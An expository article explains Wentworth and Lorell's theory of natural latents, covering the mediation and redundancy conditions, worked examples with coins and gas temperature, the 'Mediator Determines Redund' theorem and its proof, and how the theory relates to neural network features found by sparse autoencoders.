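# Natural latents: the definition, the theorems, and whether neural network features satisfy them

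## Two models that predict alike but explain differently

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that meets two conditions. Separate parts of the observed world are independent of one another given the variable's value, and an observer could work out that value from any one of those parts alone. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and beyond that you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the state of the other. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed the definition to specify when two reasoners with different internal models must share a concept. The mathematics is probability and information theory, but much of the interest in it comes from the hope of applying it to neural networks, whose internal workings nobody designed and few people can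 interpret.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment and agree on every prediction about some part of it. In the running example of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), an earlier and less formal post, that part is a row of numbers. Alice explains the numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large, messy neural network. Alice's model contains the die's bias, which neither of them observes. The question is whether Bob's network must contain it too.

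Alice and Bob may have learned from different data and may disagree about everything except the row of numbers. They must also agree on a way to divide the row into pieces, such as the first hundred numbers and the next hundred.

Matching predictions alone don't settle whether two models explain the data in the same way. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. Alice's model includes the hidden coin, which determines the chance of heads on each flip. Bob's model has no hidden coin. It gives the first flip a 50% chance of heads and the second an 82% chance of matching the first. Both models give a 41% chance of two heads, 41% of two tails, and 9% of each mixed result. A third flip would tell these two models apart, but Bob could switch to a rule that calculates the probability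 of the next result from all the flips so far. Such a rule can match Alice's predictions for any number of flips, and no part of it needs to be labelled "coin". Wentworth and Lorell want to be able to answer questions such as whether the rule still contains the coin in some coded form.

They want to answer it because people and machines may be in the same position as Alice and Bob. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* contrasts two kinds of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. One kind reduces a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. The other, which the post ranks as harder and more valuable, matches structures inside the network to things in the world that people also have concepts of. Human values raise the same difficulty. People care about friends and trees, which are variables in their own models of the world, and they did so before anyone had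 heard of quantum fields. To pursue what people care about, a machine needs some counterpart of those variables. The 2025 paper adds an example from science, where a physicist would like to know which concepts in the current theory will survive into the next one, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limit of general relativity.

### Quine's problem and the evidence against it

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave this difficulty its best-known form. Wentworth and Lorell cite his *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) for the point that models can agree on everything testable and still differ radically inside. Johannesson's *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (2022) gives the thesis roughly as the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same observations but contradicts it, and that isn't just the same theory reworded. Quine left open whether this is true.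 He also argued that translation is indeterminate. For example, a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", and both would fit the same occasions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, one of Quine's two arguments for this indeterminacy rests partly on underdetermination. Alice and Bob face both problems, because their models make identical predictions but differ internally, and they must then find out whether one has a word for what the other means.

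In practice, translation mostly works. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies pick up new words from a handful of examples. That is too little information to single out one meaning from all the conceivable ones, so a child must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. They cite no study for this, and it bears only on minds that are already much alike, since children share a brain plan with the adults who teach them. They also observe that trained neural networks appear to contain a good deal of structure that people can recognise, and that different networks seem to arrive at similar structure. This evidence extends beyond human minds, but it is not conclusive, because people wrote the text and took the photographs from which most networks learn. These observations make shared concepts look common, but Alice can't use them to work out which of her concepts she can count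 on finding in Bob's model. A guarantee of that kind needs some mathematics.

### The vocabulary of information

A *generative model* is a recipe for producing data, written as a joint probability distribution over all the variables in the model. Alice's model draws a coin, Λ, and then produces the flips X₁ and X₂. The flips are the *observables*, the variables she predicts. The coin is a *latent*, a variable she does not observe but uses to explain the observables. Alice and Bob agree on the observables when their models give the same probabilities P(X₁, X₂), even if their latents differ.

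Alice's two flips are not independent. A head on the first raises the chance of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it is evidence that she holds the heads-heavy coin. If she already knows which coin she holds, the first flip has nothing more to teach her about the second. The flips are then *conditionally independent* given the coin:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). Before any flip, Alice considers the two options for the coin equally likely, so her uncertainty is one bit. *Conditional entropy*, H(Λ | X₁), is the uncertainty about Λ that remains on average after she sees X₁. One flip leaves her 90% sure of the coin, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty remaining. A conditional entropy of zero means that the second variable determines the first. *Mutual information*, I(Λ; X₁) = H(Λ) − H(Λ | X₁), is the average reduction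 in uncertainty about Λ from seeing X₁, which is 0.53 bits here. The two flips have 0.32 bits of mutual information with each other, but none given the coin.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution Q stands in for another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose Carol ignores the hidden coin and treats the flips as independent. She gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter, and the divergence of the true distribution from hers is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information of the flips, because mutual information is the divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals.

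A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. It represents a way to split a joint distribution into factors, one for each variable given the variables that point to it. Arrows from Λ to X₁ and X₂ represent the product P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Wentworth and Lorell take the distribution as given and use the diagram as an equation that the distribution may or may not satisfy, whereas many authors use Bayes nets to define a distribution or describe causes. A distribution can satisfy a Bayes net that has unnecessary arrows. For example, if the coin and both flips were mutually independent, their distribution would satisfy every Bayes net over the three variables.

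Under this reading, a distribution satisfies a Bayes net to within an error ε when its KL divergence from the product of factors is at most ε. Alice's distribution exactly satisfies the net with the coin at the top. A net with only the two flips and no arrow between them would have an error of 0.32 bits, the figure from Carol's case.

Wentworth and Lorell draw the claim that X determines Y as Y ← X → Y. The diagram says that two copies of Y are independent given X, which is true only if Y has no randomness left once X is known. The true probability of x together with two matching copies of y is P(x, y), while the diagram gives P(x) · P(y | x) · P(y | x), which equals P(x, y) · P(y | x). The error is the average logarithm of the ratio between them, 1 / P(y | x), which is the conditional entropy H(Y | X). For the claim that a single flip determines the coin, the error is 0.47 bits. Errors in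 independence claims are also measured in bits, so a proof can add the two kinds together.

### What a feature of a neural network is

When a neural network processes an input, each neuron outputs a number, and the numbers from one layer form a vector of *activations*. A *feature* is a quantity that the network computes from its input and represents in those activations. Researchers have looked for features as simple as a curve in an image and as abstract as a famous person.

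Researchers developed the current vocabulary between 2022 and 2024, using models that are long since outdated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described features as directions in activation space. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂, the network represents them together as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. The usual example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

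According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A five-dimensional space has room for only five mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly so. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. There is less interference if features are *sparse*, meaning seldom active, because fewer are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to compress synthetic features (twenty in one setup) into a narrow layer (of five units) and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As they became sparser, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The researchers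 knew what the features were because they had created them, and they said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. To separate such mixtures they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

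x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, b a constant offset, each dᵢ a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) the strength with which that direction is active, which is zero for most directions on most inputs. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active directions. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using eight billion activation samples and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They left open whether networks are in some deep sense made of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. The training objective does not refer to the world outside the network, so a sparse autoencoder could produce a tidy dictionary whose entries match no variable in Alice's model.

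The definition of a feature soon became looser. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote both earlier papers, said that the 2022 definition had combined two claims, that a feature is a single direction and that features combine by addition and grow by scaling. He thought the second claim was much deeper, and he allowed for features that fill several dimensions, as the days of the week might if a network placed Tuesday midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday. He also warned that dictionaries miss a great deal. One with 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model it came from had information about individual coffee shops. He estimated the shortfall at two orders of magnitude or more, and expected the definitions to change again. In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell still cited a sparse-autoencoder paper from 2023 as their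 evidence that networks contain concepts people can recognise. "Feature" therefore remains a working term, most often used for a direction in activation space.

### A hypothesis about minds and a condition on distributions

Natural latents grew out of a broader idea. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) conjectured that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters for predicting the rest of the gearbox. According to the hypothesis, the physical world is full of things that can be summarized this briefly, the summaries are the concepts people ordinarily think with, and a wide range of learning systems will find the same ones. Wentworth hoped to develop an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would detect the abstractions in any environment and write them down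 in a standard form.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, observed that people were using the name for two different claims. One, which they called the universality hypothesis, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The other is that a particular piece of mathematics, then phrased in terms of redundant or conserved information, describes those abstractions well. They also pointed out that universality requires the useful abstractions to be roughly discrete as well as few. If one system tracked a gear's speed and another its temperature, both could still be using parts of the same set of concepts. But if every system tracked a differently weighted sum of speed and temperature, there would be no common set.

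Wentworth and Lorell began posting the mathematics of natural latents online in late 2023. Its main advance over earlier versions was tolerating approximation, without which it could hardly apply to a real gas or a trained network. The post with the die and the neural network followed in May 2024. In a draft of the paper dated 17 March 2025, the question was when one agent's latents "can be faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. The September 2025 version made this precise by changing the question to when one agent's latents are a function of the other's. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the whole agenda.

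The definition is much more modest than the hypothesis. It is a condition on a joint distribution of observables and a latent, with no reference to minds or networks, and anyone who has the distribution can check it with a calculation, as with the two coins. A natural latent can exist in an environment where no network ever learns to represent it. Two networks can also share a feature that is not a natural latent of anything, perhaps because they had the same training data or architecture. Wentworth and Lorell say that why minds converge was not the main focus of their 2025 paper, and they offer only informal reasons to expect that optimised systems will often use natural latents. They prove that the condition implies a guarantee about Bob's model, assuming that his latents also fully account for the connection between the observables.

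## The two conditions and their versions

A natural latent contains all the information that the parts of a system share, and nothing that belongs to one part alone. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which one person draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper and sends a copy of the green lines to a friend, who adds new purple lines at random. Once you know where the green lines are, the rest of one picture won't help you guess the rest of the other, so the green lines account for everything the two pictures share and satisfy the mediation condition exactly. You can also trace the green lines from either picture, so they satisfy the redundancy condition exactly.

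Either condition is easy to meet alone. If the latent is a complete copy of the first picture, the pictures are independent given the latent, because it leaves nothing about the first picture to learn. But the copy's purple lines can't be recovered from the second picture, so it fails redundancy, which rules out latents that contain too much. A constant, such as the number 7, can be worked out from either picture because it never varies, but it doesn't explain why the green lines match. This is the *trivial latent*, and it fails mediation, which rules out latents that contain too little.

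*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post on how to find natural latents without guessing them first, defines a latent over the observables X as any conditional distribution P(Λ | X). This means any rule, deterministic or random, for producing a value of Λ from the observables. A latent therefore need not be a hidden object in the world. The unknown bias of a coin is a latent over a series of flips, but so is the share of heads, which anyone can count.

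### Mediation

A latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁, …, Xₙ if they are independent of one another given Λ. Their joint distribution then factorises as

P(X₁, …, Xₙ, Λ) = P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

The mediation error is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the product on the right. With two observables, the divergence is the average of log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | λ) / (P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ))], which is the *conditional mutual information*:

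I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = H(X₁ | Λ) − H(X₁ | X₂, Λ)

This is how much someone who already knows Λ can still learn about X₁ from X₂. For the trivial latent, it equals I(X₁; X₂), which is all the information X₁ and X₂ share.

### Redundancy, deterministic and stochastic

A latent is a *redund* if you can determine its value from each observable alone. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which you can see in any small patch of a picture of the bicycle. The colour might still fail to mediate, because the patches could also share something else, such as the reddish light of a sunset.

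The *deterministic* version of redundancy is the literal reading of this definition. In the exact case, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In the approximate case, the error for each observable is the conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ). Λ is a natural latent to within ε if the mediation error and all the redundancy errors are at most ε.

The *stochastic* version is weaker. The value of Λ may stay uncertain, provided that each observable gives the same information about it as all the observables together. With two observables, this corresponds to the factorisation

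P(X₁, X₂, Λ) = P(X₁, X₂) · P(Λ | X₁)

and to a matching one with P(Λ | X₂) at the end. The KL errors of these factorisations are I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). Each is the extra information about the latent that an observer gains from one observable after seeing the other. All the errors in the stochastic version are therefore conditional mutual informations, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the main theorem in that language.

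A simple identity connects the two versions:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₁) − H(Λ | X₁, X₂)

A latent with discrete values never has negative entropy, so its stochastic error is never larger than its deterministic error. With Alice's bag of two coins, one flip leaves her with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin she holds, and a second flip reduces this to 0.26 bits on average. The deterministic error is the 0.47 bits left after one flip, and the stochastic error is the 0.21 bits that the second flip removes on average.

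It follows that every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with the same ε, but the converse is false. Suppose you add the result of an unrelated coin toss to the green lines and treat the pair as a single latent. The pictures contain no information about the toss, so the stochastic errors are still zero, but the deterministic errors rise to one bit. According to the 2025 post *$500 Bounty Problem*, a stochastic natural latent can contain any amount of such noise. The post offered a reward for a proof that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, another deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) announced a machine-checked proof with a large constant factor.

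Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic version in an earlier paper because they worried that the deterministic one would be too narrow to apply to reality. They later called that paper mediocre. The stochastic version gave less satisfying guarantees about translation between models, and they had to attach the same awkward caveat to everything.

### Strong and weak redundancy

With three or more observables, the redundancy condition has two versions, which differ in how many observables are needed to recover the latent. Under *strong redundancy*, any single observable is enough. For example, you can put a thermometer into any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium and get the same reading. Under *weak redundancy*, you may need all the observables except one, but any one can be left out. For example, if you roll a biased die 1,000 times, any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate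 of the bias as the full set. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* uses the weak version as its general definition for n observables.

In the table, X₋ᵢ stands for all the observables except Xᵢ. Every version also includes the mediation condition, whose error must be zero in the exact form and at most ε in the approximate form.

| Version | What an observer needs | Exact form, for every i | Approximate form, for every i | Also implies |
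|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, strong | Any one observable, to determine Λ | H(Λ ∣ Xᵢ) = 0 | H(Λ ∣ Xᵢ) ≤ ε | All the other versions |
| Deterministic, weak | All observables but any one, to determine Λ | H(Λ ∣ X₋ᵢ) = 0 | H(Λ ∣ X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε | Stochastic, weak |
| Stochastic, strong | Any one observable, to learn as much about Λ as from all of them | I(Λ; X₋ᵢ ∣ Xᵢ) = 0 | I(Λ; X₋ᵢ ∣ Xᵢ) ≤ ε | Stochastic, weak |
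| Stochastic, weak | All observables but any one, to learn as much about Λ as from all of them | I(Λ; Xᵢ ∣ X₋ᵢ) = 0 | I(Λ; Xᵢ ∣ X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε | None of the others |

An exact natural latent of any kind is also an approximate one of the same kind, for every ε. Strong redundancy implies weak redundancy because a latent that can be determined from any single observable can also be determined from all but one of them. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two observables, because leaving one out leaves a single observable.

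The choice can change the error enormously. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a test with 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity, where the noise is half as large as the quantity's own spread. The measurements are independent given the quantity, so the mediation error is zero. The stochastic redundancy error is 2.14 bits in the strong version and 0.03 bits in the weak one. A single measurement leaves a lot to learn from the other 23, whereas 23 measurements leave very little to learn from the last. (If a constant replaced the quantity, the mediation error would be 24.6 bits.)

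*You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets* proposes versions in between, which choose any collection of groups of observables and require each group to be enough to recover the latent. Everyday concepts probably need something of this kind. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that you can't recognise a dog from one of its atoms. Wentworth agreed, and added that weak redundancy requires too little, because you could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He would like a condition based on random subsets of, say, 2% of the atoms. The obvious formulation fails because information can be encoded so that any 2% of the variables reveal it while any smaller set reveals nothing, although each variable would have to be enormous.

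A common way around the problem is to group the observables into larger chunks. Any one dog might have three legs, so Wentworth and Lorell treat large random groups of dogs as the parts of the system and look for statistical properties that you could estimate from any group. Similarly, grouping 1,000 die rolls into two observables of 500 rolls each turns weak redundancy over the rolls into approximate strong redundancy over the chunks.

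### The temperature of a gas

One example is a sealed container of gas at equilibrium whose temperature you don't know. The observables are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two widely separated chunks of the gas, each small compared with the container. Even a cubic-micrometre chunk of air contains about 25 million molecules, and their average energy fixes the temperature to within a few hundredths of a degree. Either chunk therefore gives you nearly the same temperature, so the temperature approximately satisfies redundancy.

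Wentworth and Lorell argue for mediation by appealing to chaos. Collisions scramble the motions of the molecules, so once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk barely helps you predict the other. They present this as intuition and don't calculate an error. However, the laws of motion preserve information, so a gas that was once warmer at one end will retain very subtle correlations among its molecules after it reaches a uniform temperature. An observer with unlimited computing power could exploit these correlations, so the approximate independence is best understood as a claim about observers with ordinary computing power.

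The example also depends on the choice of chunks. Molecules collide across a shared boundary, so two adjacent chunks have more in common than their temperature. If the chunks were single molecules, redundancy would fail, because molecules at the same temperature move at widely different speeds. The parts can also be separated in time. In an isolated gas, the average energy is approximately a natural latent between the gas's current state and its state much later, when chaos has wiped out the other details.

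### A coin of unknown bias

We can calculate the errors for a coin whose bias Λ, the chance of heads, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The observables are two batches of 1,000 flips each. Wentworth and Lorell use the same set-up in a worked example and give the necessary distributions.

Before any flips, every number of heads in a batch from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so the entropy of the count is log₂ 1001, or 9.97 bits. After you see one batch, the entropy of the other batch's count falls to 6.08 bits on average. The order of heads and tails within a batch doesn't help predict the other batch. The two batches therefore share 3.88 bits.

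The batches are independent given the exact bias, so the bias has zero mediation error. Its stochastic redundancy error is the extra information about the bias that you get from the second batch after seeing the first. The second batch doubles the amount of data, which halves the variance of your estimate and divides its standard deviation by √2. The redundancy error is therefore about log₂ √2, or half a bit, at any reasonable batch size. It is 0.49 bits for batches of 100 flips and 0.50 bits for batches of 1,000 or a million.

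The shared information grows by one bit each time the batch size quadruples, from 2.25 bits for batches of 100 flips to 8.9 bits for batches of a million. The redundancy error stays the same in bits, so it falls from 22% of the shared information with 100 flips to 13% with 1,000 and 6% with a million. The bias is therefore a better natural latent for larger batches.

At the other extreme, suppose each batch is a single flip. The redundancy error is now 0.20 bits, lower than the earlier 0.50. But two single flips share only 0.08 bits, so a constant would do better, with a mediation error of 0.08 bits and no redundancy error. An error in bits means little without comparing it to the information that the observables share.

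Weak redundancy needs the same comparison. If you treat 1,000 flips as 1,000 separate observables, the stochastic error for each is the information about the bias you would gain from one flip after seeing the other 999. This is about 1 / (2n ln 2) bits for n flips, or 0.0007 bits here. One flip shares 0.28 bits with the rest, so the error is also small in relative terms. But the error bounds that Wentworth and Lorell prove grow with the number of observables, and a thousand errors of 0.0007 bits add up to about 0.7 bits, so in practice this is not hundreds of times better than an error of half a bit. For this reason, they recommend dividing the flips into two large batches.

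### Why the observed frequency is not a natural latent

The share of heads among the 1,000 flips is usually within a percentage point or two of the coin's bias, but it is not as good a latent, because the flips are independent given the bias and dependent given the exact share. Suppose you know that there were exactly 617 heads, and you have seen every flip except the last. The last flip must be heads if you have counted 616 heads so far, and tails if you have counted 617.

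Given the frequency, one flip shares 0.72 bits of information with the other 999, compared with zero given the bias. Weak redundancy also fails, because an observer who has seen all the flips but one still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the exact frequency. That is about a thousand times the error for the bias, and more than the 0.28 bits that the flip shares with the rest unconditionally.

The problem is that the last digits of the frequency depend on this particular set of flips, while the last digits of the bias don't. If you round the frequency to the nearest tenth, a single flip will rarely change it, and it will usually match the rounded bias.

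### Why a real-valued latent needs rounding

The bias has a stochastic redundancy error of half a bit, but its deterministic error is infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and no finite number of flips can determine them all. After one batch of 1,000 flips, you can be fairly sure of the first few binary digits of the bias but know almost nothing about the later ones. If you keep ten digits, the remaining uncertainty is 5.6 bits, and each further digit adds nearly one more bit. The deterministic error is also infinite for the temperature of a gas, or any other latent on a continuous scale that the observables don't determine perfectly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore describes a die's bias as a deterministic natural latent only "to reasonable precision".

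Rounding makes the deterministic error finite but increases the mediation error. If you know only that a coin favours heads, the first batch still contains information about how strongly, and therefore about the second batch. The table gives approximate errors in bits for several latents over two batches of 1,000 flips. Where the two batches have different redundancy errors, the table gives the larger one.

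| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error | Deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the bias is above one half | 2.94 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The bias to three binary digits | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| The bias to four binary digits | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| The bias to ten binary digits | near 0 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| The exact bias | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |
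| The frequency of heads in all 2,000 flips | 5.09 | 6.08 | 6.08 |
| The complete first batch | 0 | 722 | 722 |

Wentworth and Lorell calculated a similar figure for whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this. That is slightly more than the 0.04 bits in the table because the first batch's majority depends on chance in its own flips as well as on the bias.

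A discussion below *$500 Bounty Problem* describes the same trade-off for 32 coins, each with a five-digit binary label giving its bias. Dropping the later digits makes the label easier to recover from the flips but leaves more of the connection between batches unexplained. In the table, four digits give the best balance: the mediation error and the deterministic redundancy error are both about half a bit, compared with 3.88 bits of shared information. With larger batches, you could keep more digits for about the same error. The batches would also share more information, so the rounded bias would come closer to being a deterministic natural latent.

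## What the two conditions guarantee

A redund can contain only information that the observables share, and a mediator must contain all of that information. Any mediator should therefore contain any redund, even if the two come from different people's models. Wentworth and Lorell call this result "Mediator Determines Redund" and derive all their guarantees about translation from it.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two observables. Information can travel between them only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

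The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities can only always be equal if both are constant. Λ′ therefore has a single value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

### The proof with errors

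When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes an inequality in bits:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the redund given the mediator. The right side contains the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′. The proof uses standard rules of information theory and assumes that Λ′ is discrete.

First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

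H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).

The other term, I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ), is what Λ′ reveals about X₁ to someone who knows Λ. The pair (Λ′, X₂) reveals at least as much as Λ′ alone, and the chain rule for mutual information splits the pair's contribution in two:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

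The first part is the mediation error. The second is how much information X₁ adds about Λ′ when Λ and X₂ are already known. It can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about Λ′, which is at most H(Λ′ | X₂). Adding the three bounds gives the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with Bayes nets instead. They start from X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which holds to within the mediation error. Their main tool, the "Dangly Bit Lemma", lets them attach an extra copy of a variable Y to any variable X in a diagram, which adds H(Y | X) bits of error. They use it twice, to attach one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂, which gives the chain Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′. Then they remove X₁ and X₂ by summing over their values, which can't increase the KL divergence. This leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, their diagram for "Λ determines Λ′". The total error is the mediation error plus one redundancy error for each copy.

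With more than two observables, the same bound holds under strong redundancy, because you can apply the proof to any two observables and ignore the rest. Under weak redundancy, recovering Λ′ may take nearly all of the observables, so there may not be two separate groups that each determine it. The proof then has to handle the observables one at a time, which adds an error term for each. Even if Λ mediates perfectly, the bound becomes H(Λ′ | X) + Σᵢ H(Λ′ | X₋ᵢ), where X is all the observables and X₋ᵢ is all but the i-th, so it grows with the number of observables.

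### The majority in 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The mediator Λ is the exact bias. The redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates perfectly, and the first batch determines its own median. The only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median given the second batch.

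They check this figure with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so the other batch's median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. With a uniform prior, the chance of this is 6%, and the median's uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

The published theorem uses a single ε for both redundancy conditions, so it counts the 0.058 bits twice and bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to halve this bound by tracking the two errors separately. The inequality above already tracks them separately, since its three terms are 0, 0 and 0.058. The true uncertainty is even lower, about 0.041 bits, because knowing the exact bias reduces it more than estimating the bias from a second batch.

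These figures are averages, and the uncertainty is very unevenly spread. A bias of 0.6 makes a majority of heads almost certain, while knowing that the bias is exactly 0.5 doesn't help predict the majority at all. More than half a bit of uncertainty remains for about 4% of the possible biases. A small average error in bits can therefore hide a complete failure of translation in rare cases, which matters if those are the cases you care about.

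### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either role in the theorem. Let N be a natural latent whose errors are all at most ε, and let M be any other mediator with an error of at most ε. Since N is a redund, M determines it to within 3ε:

H(N | M) ≤ 3ε

No mediator can contain much less than N, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator. In the example of the two drawings, a complete copy of the first drawing is a mediator, and it contains the green lines.

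If R is any redund with errors of at most ε, then H(R | N) ≤ 3ε because N is a mediator. No such redund can contain much information that is not in N, so the natural latent is also the largest redund. For example, the number of green lines is a redund because you can count them in either drawing, and it follows from their positions.

If N and N′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other to within 3ε. When ε = 0, they differ only in their labels, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

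The errors determine how close to unique a natural latent must be. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the first four binary digits of the bias have a mediation error of 0.54 bits and redundancy errors of 0.51 bits each. By the theorem, any other latent with the same errors leaves at most 1.56 bits of uncertainty about these digits. The digits contain only four bits in total, so the two latents could still differ considerably.

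Uniqueness can also be shown without the theorem. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as a mediator that every other mediator approximately determines, so any two minimal mediators must determine each other. The same holds for maximal redunds, which approximately determine every other redund. But both definitions refer to every possible latent, and nobody can check them all. The two conditions for a natural latent involve only the latent itself and the observables, and the theorem shows that meeting them is enough for uniqueness.

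Wentworth and Lorell also take the two properties as informal reasons to expect different minds to converge on natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a channel with limited bandwidth should tend to carry the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when any one input is unreliable should tend to rely on the largest redund. These are intuitions about what optimisation favours, and neither follows from the theorem.

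### Translating between Alice and Bob

Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ without inspecting his model. She assumes that they assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and that both latents mediate between these variables. Under these assumptions, Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λᴬ is guaranteed to be a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

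That a natural latent is sufficient follows directly from the central theorem, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redund. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ H(Λᴬ | X₁) + H(Λᴬ | X₂)

If Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every mediator Bob could use, it must be a natural latent. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, in a model that generates all of X₁ first and then generates X₂ from it. X₁ mediates perfectly, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Her latent is therefore a redund, and because it also mediates, it is a natural latent.

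The argument also works when the conditions hold only approximately. If Alice's guarantee holds to within ε bits for every mediator, her redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are at most ε, her guarantee holds to within 2ε bits for any exact mediator.

With three or more observables, X₁ alone might not mediate between the others, but any set of variables is independent given all but one of them. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use all the observables except one as his latent. This shows that weak redundancy is necessary, but not strong redundancy.

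The necessity result assumes that Alice's latent must translate for every Bob, including one who has memorised the raw data by using X₁ as his latent. If Alice has good reason to think that the real Bob is different, her latent could translate without being natural. For example, the first ten binary digits of a coin's bias have a redundancy error of 5.6 bits over two batches of 1,000 flips, so they are far from a natural latent. But if Bob's model also contains the exact bias, he has all ten digits. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only "absent further constraints".

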